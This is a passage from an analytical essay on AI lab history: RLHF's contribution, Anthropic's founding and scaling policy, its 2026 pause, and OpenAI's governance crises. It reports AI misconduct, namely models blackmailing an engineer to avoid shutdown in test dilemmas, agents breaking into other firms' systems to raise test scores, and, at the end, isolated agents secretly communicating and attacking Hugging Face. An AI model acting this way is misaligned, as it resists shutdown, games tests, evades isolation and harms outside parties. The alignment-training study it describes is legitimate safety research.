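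They also estimated this in weeks, though neither could check the figures. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought eight to 16 weeks, because he expected a larger share of the new money to go directly towards AGI. He was even more worried about Google and Microsoft racing each other, which would also make AI harder to regulate.

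Christiano also thought other companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Habryka replied that only Anthropic had done so, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had Sparrow, but Irving had also come from OpenAI, so it is hard to find an independent example. Christiano's best candidate was Schulman, who he thought would have built something like ChatGPT without the earlier work. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that he would have held off if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

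Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because others would have invented it anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or in a better way can still be valuable. That is true, but doing so can also add to the harm. Inventing RLHF a year early would give safety researchers an extra year to study it, but also give companies an extra year to sell it.

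Christiano also opposed making AI less useful as a way to slow it down. He compared that tactic to opposing a simpler tax system so that paying tax would stay unpleasant and voters would resist new taxes. The comparison works if ordinary usefulness has little to do with danger, but less well if useful products pay for the next, more dangerous model.

### RLHF as a first step

Christiano worked on RLHF mainly because he thought harder alignment problems were difficult to study until somebody had solved the basic ones. Researchers who warned that RLHF would eventually fail had no working example to show sceptics until someone built it. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also needed models that could learn from costly human judgements.

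The next steps came much later than he had planned. He had hoped to prototype a more advanced method, in which people use AI helpers to judge difficult work, by the end of 2018. He later said that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with one of its smaller versions, and was off by a factor of about 100. The criticism he found most convincing was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with smaller models.

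Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising very capable AI, and says neither went very far. Anthropic replaced some human raters with AI, starting with a method it called Constitutional AI. Ngo sees this as handing the checking over to the systems that need to be checked. It could also count as the next step in Christiano's approach, because he had always wanted people and AI to judge outputs together. Which description is better depends on whether the AI judges detect things people would miss or share the faults of the models they judge.

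### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models until someone found out how to use them, and would then have caught up abruptly. This was a version of the overhang argument, which favours using up easy progress early. He applied the same argument to scaling, preferring a world in which the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to train to one in which it costs $1 billion, because developers in the second world could quickly increase their spending.

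He didn't think this justified every advance. He guessed that speeding up AI had been good for the world until around GPT-3 and probably harmful since, though less harmful than it looked.

The argument works only if something slows progress later. Suppose that AI's abilities double every year and a new method immediately makes them 10% better. Every later milestone then arrives log₂(1.1) years early, or about 50 days. That shift is the same however early the gain comes, so this model doesn't produce the growing lead that some of Christiano's critics expected from a small early gain. Progress also never slows later to cancel the 50 days. For it to slow, it would have to depend on something else that improves at its own pace, such as the supply of chips, so that researchers who got ahead of it had to wait.

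ChatGPT is a bad example for the argument because it led investors to give companies money for more chips, which helped increase the supply. In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of America's real GDP growth, according to a figure Ngo cites. Altman had told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the compute overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, and concluded that he had been lying about his motives.

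Ngo thinks the argument has also become incoherent, because many who accepted it now expect AI systems to start improving their own software very quickly without more chips. A reader replied that this would still happen more slowly if it began when there were fewer chips, which is a good answer in principle. But another reader expected it to begin just as spending on hardware was growing fastest. In that case, an early start would have gained nothing and lost years of preparation.

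A smaller case is more favourable to Christiano. Language models reason better if they write out their steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. At least one researcher knew this more than a year before it became widely known and kept fairly quiet about it. Someone else urged the research group EleutherAI not to publicise it, and is now unsure whether that achieved anything. Christiano thinks the delay had almost no effect, because the technique became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it. If he is right, safety researchers can't slow AI much by withholding ideas that are easy to rediscover. That makes RLHF look less harmful, but it also weakens the claim that anyone needed to publish RLHF early to prevent an abrupt jump.

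### What alignment training had achieved by 2026

The safety benefit is easier to judge in later models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that leading AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues including Leike and Sam Marks, investigated the causes and tried several remedies.

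They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Most of it had been RLHF on ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That training was enough for a chatbot, but its effects didn't carry over well when the model could send emails and act on its own. In such cases the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

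The team tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation in similar dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Using the reward model from Anthropic's own RLHF to choose the examples worked even less well. The team thinks this reward model was bad at evaluating such situations, as one would expect of a model trained on people's opinions of chats.

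Examples in which the AI also gave good ethical reasons for its choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. The team then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma instead and the AI gives advice. These achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better in a separate automated audit covering other kinds of misconduct. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores without reducing misconduct in such audits.

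Another experiment used documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, together with stories about admirable AIs. These reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that alignment training can do more than make a model pleasant to talk to. They are also a reason to distrust a good score on a test that resembles the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had been trained with the broader methods.

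The results do less to justify the early work on RLHF. Much of the improvement came from supervised training on better examples and documents, which supports Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable but weakens his case that it was an essential first step. The team did start from models that could already hold a conversation and explain their choices. RLHF had helped to produce those abilities, but so had supervised learning and the models' size.

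Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim to have stopped models from learning to cheat for rewards. They can't rule out that Claude would do something catastrophic in a situation they haven't tested. They say that models aren't yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that alignment training works, because even a badly aligned model might not have been able to cause one.

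### A comparison that would show the net effect

Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although automated tools can now count common failures such as deception and flattery. A lower count doesn't show whether the research made models safer or mainly more useful, because customers dislike those failures too.

A company could partly answer this question by training several versions of the same pretrained model, including one with only supervised training and another that also had RLHF, with the same budget for human work. Researchers would measure how useful each version was and how often it misbehaved on long tasks unlike those in its training. If the RLHF version was more useful but misbehaved just as often, RLHF's main benefit was commercial. If it behaved better than equally useful versions, RLHF also contributed to safety. Repeating the test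 on larger models would show whether any safety benefit shrinks as models become more capable.

No experiment of this kind can measure the time lost. To measure it, historians would need to know when teams without safety researchers from OpenAI began training chatbots on human preferences, and how much of the investment after November 2022 came from plans companies had made before ChatGPT. The useful comparison would match AI systems by ability rather than by date, because a world without RLHF might have had less capable models in 2026 and more time to study them.

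Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing four weeks, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, would then raise the risk by about 0.15 points, and losing 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's, would raise it by about 0.6. To be worthwhile, alignment training would only have to reduce the risk by more than the lost time raises it. It could easily do so if it keeps working on much more capable models, but if it only makes today's models behave well, it increased the risk overall, even by Christiano's estimate of a few weeks.

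## Did leaving OpenAI to found a safer laboratory work?

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. They had told the company that their new project would probably focus more on research than on products. The project became Anthropic. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's share sale in November 2026 was the largest on record.

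### Who left and why

Anthropic started in 2021 with several of the people who best knew how to build a model like GPT-3. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann came from the GPT-3 team, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on scaling laws. Daniela Amodei had run safety and policy at OpenAI, and Jack Clark had been its policy director. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks.

Those who left OpenAI said little in public about their reasons at the time. In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that scaling needed to go together with work on safety. In a 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman he denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

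Hao's account in *Empire of AI* is more personal. She reports that Amodei was shocked by how much Altman had promised Microsoft, and that he and his sister felt Altman had manipulated them. Both accounts could be true, because Amodei may have cared less about the terms of the deal than about what he thought they showed about Altman.

Amodei and Altman seem to have disagreed mainly about who could be trusted with models like GPT-3 and how to release them. Amodei had helped build GPT-3, so speed was probably not the issue, and nobody should have expected his new laboratory to be slow.

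### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the founders' theory. Amodei believed that the danger from AI depended on the choices developers made, and that a careful company could make other companies' models safer as well as its own. Those companies could adopt the safety methods it published, and would have to match its practices to attract the best researchers. Its published analyses of risk would also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

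For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

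Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to run two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad bargain, because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can lead on safety from second place, though less powerfully. If so, the additional influence from being first must by itself justify the extra speed.

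The other half of the theory was that safety researchers need strong models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, give researchers an almost endless supply of valuable material.

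This is a good argument for slowing down now, but an awkward one for a company whose first paper, in 2021, treated language models as ready for alignment research. If Amodei is right about 2023, much of what researchers learned from earlier models may have helped only a little with the most serious risks. They did learn how to train assistants, and Anthropic couldn't have built the models it studies now without building weaker ones first.

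### Holding Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic chose to use Claude for safety research rather than release it. In March 2023 it began selling access to Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

This is some of the best evidence that the founders were sincere, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot without outside pressure to wait. The decision also shows a weakness in the theory. Few outsiders knew that Anthropic was holding anything back, so other companies could not follow its example. If a false rumour of an Anthropic chatbot did hurry ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's existence put pressure on OpenAI even though Anthropic had held back.

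### Money and the frontier

Anthropic's first investors included people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in 2021. Most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised the next year came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. Like OpenAI before it, Anthropic then took money from cloud companies that also sold it computing power. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, and Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024.

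The founders had presented safety as a reason to be at the frontier, but investors wanted a company that could beat its competitors. In a 2023 pitch obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid racing, although a company that expected this outcome might want to lead out of sincere concern for safety.

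In March 2023 Anthropic also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Anthropic had never publicly promised to stay behind, but some supporters had thought it would, and it had done little to correct them.

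Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". Amodei denies that the company has simply pursued money, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### The promise to pause

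The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023, was its main attempt to limit itself in advance. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability, for instance at helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If it couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

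The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how that exception grew from a footnote. The history below combines their analysis with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards aren't ready. It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. |
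| 2.0 | October 2024 | The promise stays, but the exception now covers any developer that passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The promise stays. Anthropic stops promising to define the tests for each safety level before it builds models at the level below. |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The promise stays. Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
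| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise and commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may consider pausing in other situations too. |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | No change to the terms for pausing. |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold on which its remaining commitments to delay depend. |

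Under version 3.4, which was still current in early December, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither situation looks likely to arise soon. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom rule out a competitor catching up. The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of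 AI progress. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not meet this second test by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Two months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave no figure, but that sounds much closer to the threshold.

In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the policy had worked only in some ways. It had pushed staff to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, but the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies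 finished. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without its help.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company wanted to respond more flexibly and not tie itself "to the mast".

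Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that a promise to pause gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow, and they value the new reports on overall risk, though Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also appreciates the honesty but concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

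The competitive argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when it was already clear that Anthropic had rivals who might not stop. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. That may be true, but Anthropic announced the promise prominently and put the exception in a footnote. OpenAI's founders had done much the same with openness. In both cases, this was most likely to mislead people deciding whether to join or support the laboratory.

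### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the main and most expensive stage of training. He said Anthropic needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and he was willing to extend it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

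The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

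In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the 42 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and can presumably use those methods when training starts in January.

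On the same group's figures, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over the research, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so even the 60-day wait would provide at most about a third of that time. These estimates aren't independent of one another, and they are medians of a wide range of outcomes.

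The estimate of two or three days leaves out the staff transfers, which might slow Anthropic's capabilities research by more. It also doesn't measure whether the next model will be safer or harder to steal, which were the main reasons Amodei gave. If six weeks of security work prevented someone from stealing the model, it would have been worthwhile even if the frontier advanced on schedule, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it prevented a theft.

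Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. Lifland disagrees with the goal and the timescale. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He therefore considers the delay a small step in the right direction.

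Others were harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returned to a comparison he had made after the September essay. He had likened AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf doesn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace for everyone. Speaking about earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not ad hoc decisions.

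Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors weren't very worried about the six-week delay. But some of the company's former allies were not reassured. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading.

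### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Two of OpenAI's founders also decided that the answer to unsafe AI was a new laboratory. Musk started xAI in 2023, arguing that an AI made as curious as possible would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. xAI released a chatbot, Grok, within months and became another competitor at the frontier. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that selling nothing before then would protect it from commercial pressure. Investors had given it about $3 billion by the following spring. But a laboratory that releases nothing sets few examples for others to follow, and in late 2025 Sutskever said he might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Anthropic's approach gives it more influence than Sutskever's but puts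 it under far more pressure to compete.

### What rivals copied

The scaling policy is the clearest success for Anthropic's theory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic, and some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, which they say became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

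Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit. The evaluators now called METR had helped develop the idea. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit, and in May 2024 Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind. Anthropic gave the others a working example and showed that a company could adopt such a framework and still prosper, and governments gave them another reason to follow.

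There is much less evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's restraint. They released chatbots while Anthropic held Claude back. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, but Altman said that a security breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that breach, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a test. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down, but they didn't have to give anything up to do so.

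It is also unclear how much Anthropic sped up its rivals. They were already racing one another, and Google's biggest shock came from ChatGPT. But a company that leads, hires from the others and competes for their customers must add to the pressure on them. The best evidence of how much is probably in the companies' internal records.

Those records could separate the two effects. If managers moved a training run or launch forward after hearing about a new Claude model, they were trying to keep pace with Anthropic. If they adopted a safety measure after losing recruits to Anthropic, and no regulator had asked for it, Amodei's theory worked as he describes. It would also help to know whether the measures ever delayed a release, since a framework that never does is much easier to copy.

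The February rewrite is another test of Anthropic's influence on other companies, which could weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them. Williams and Freund fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own. If they do so without adopting its new risk reports, Anthropic's example will have undone the gains from the race to the top. Any that keep stronger promises than Anthropic's probably had their own reasons for making them.

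Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). By then its next model may already be in training. If a company that has had no recent accident and faces no legal requirement to wait delays a model it was ready to train, that would be some evidence that others follow Anthropic's example when doing so is expensive.

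## Did the structures built to protect the missions hold?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because its board could rewrite the policy containing it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expected commercial pressure on promises like this and set up bodies meant to resist it.

A body like this has to find out what the company is doing, and it needs the legal power to stop it. Its members' interests must not depend on the company's success, and they must be willing to act when doing so requires sacrifice.

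### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the sale agreement put this board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. That was a major concession on paper, but it gave the board little to do until someone decided that DeepMind had built AGI.

Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's oversight board at SpaceX in August 2015. Two months earlier he had agreed to Altman's plan for a competing laboratory, so a board member was about to become DeepMind's rival. By most accounts the board never met again, and Google never published a list of its members.

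Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman then tried to get stronger protection. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate DeepMind from Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. A council mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

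DeepMind's founders were willing to act but had almost no bargaining power. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debts that year. Google had agreed to an ethics board when several buyers wanted DeepMind. Once Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers, it did not need to offer anything more.

### Five days in November 2023

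OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted. It governed the capped-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. In November 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of its six seats. The other three directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three others had left that year, and the board hadn't agreed on replacements.

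The outside directors had come to believe they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Altman said a safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. McCauley learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the panel's approval. Toner later said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

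In October Toner published a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Meanwhile Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

On Friday 17 November the four of them dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

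Investors and senior staff spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which left them to guess the reason. When executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. She was right that the board's legal duty was to humanity and not to the company, but it was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs were at stake. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company.

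On Sunday Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had been trying to bring him back, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

By Monday morning most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

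Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft, which had no vote during the crisis, gained a non-voting observer seat and gave it up in July 2024.

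Microsoft had leverage without a vote on OpenAI's board. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so staff who moved to Microsoft could have carried on with much the same work. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella told an interviewer that Monday. Staff also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

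### What later evidence added

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Those conclusions are compatible with Toner's account, because a board that can't trust the chief executive's reports about safety has a safety problem even if no product has yet gone wrong.

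Sutskever's October 2025 deposition made the directors look less careful. He testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board wasn't obviously friendly with Altman. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he hadn't checked some of the stories with the people they concerned. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had expected the staff not to feel strongly about the removal either way.

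The board's information was therefore patchy and partly second-hand. But the board had full legal power, its three outside members held no shares in OpenAI, and it was willing to act. It lost because the people and computers that made OpenAI valuable could go elsewhere. If the directors had published their examples on the Friday, they might have kept some staff on their side, though anyone with shares to sell would still have had a reason to want Altman back.

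### Superalignment and the exit agreements

Safety researchers inside the company knew far more than any outside director. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

This was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of what it had in July 2023 would be 10% of its total a year later and 2.5% after three years. The team doesn't seem to have received even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

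Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, saying that this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Such moves may sometimes do that, but this one left nobody to ask what had happened to the fifth of the compute. *OpenAI Report Card* counts Superalignment as the first of four safety teams OpenAI dissolved in about two years. Although the team was well informed, it had no power because it depended on the company's managers for everything it used.

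In the same week Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, or they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them.

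A board that hears about problems mainly from managers needs former staff to be free to talk. The agreements also make this history harder to write, because if someone left OpenAI before May 2024 and stayed silent, that is weak evidence that they had no complaints.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, when her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two officials agreed to the revised plan in October 2025.

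The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% and employees and other investors hold 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

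The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, although Not For Private Gain points out that this right isn't exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself, or to give any other shareholders a vote on directors.

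The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the safety terms. The two most important are that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, and that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He has no seat on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

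OpenAI must also meet Bonta's office regularly and give it 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's consent. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritises safety.

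Legally, this is much stronger than anything DeepMind's founders obtained. But the Foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and the agreement leaves its board free to give them up. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as safety matters. The agreement gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the committee's only explicit power to halt anything applies to releases.

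### The attack on Hugging Face

That distinction mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models did serious damage before their release. About 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain assembled this account mostly from OpenAI's disclosures.

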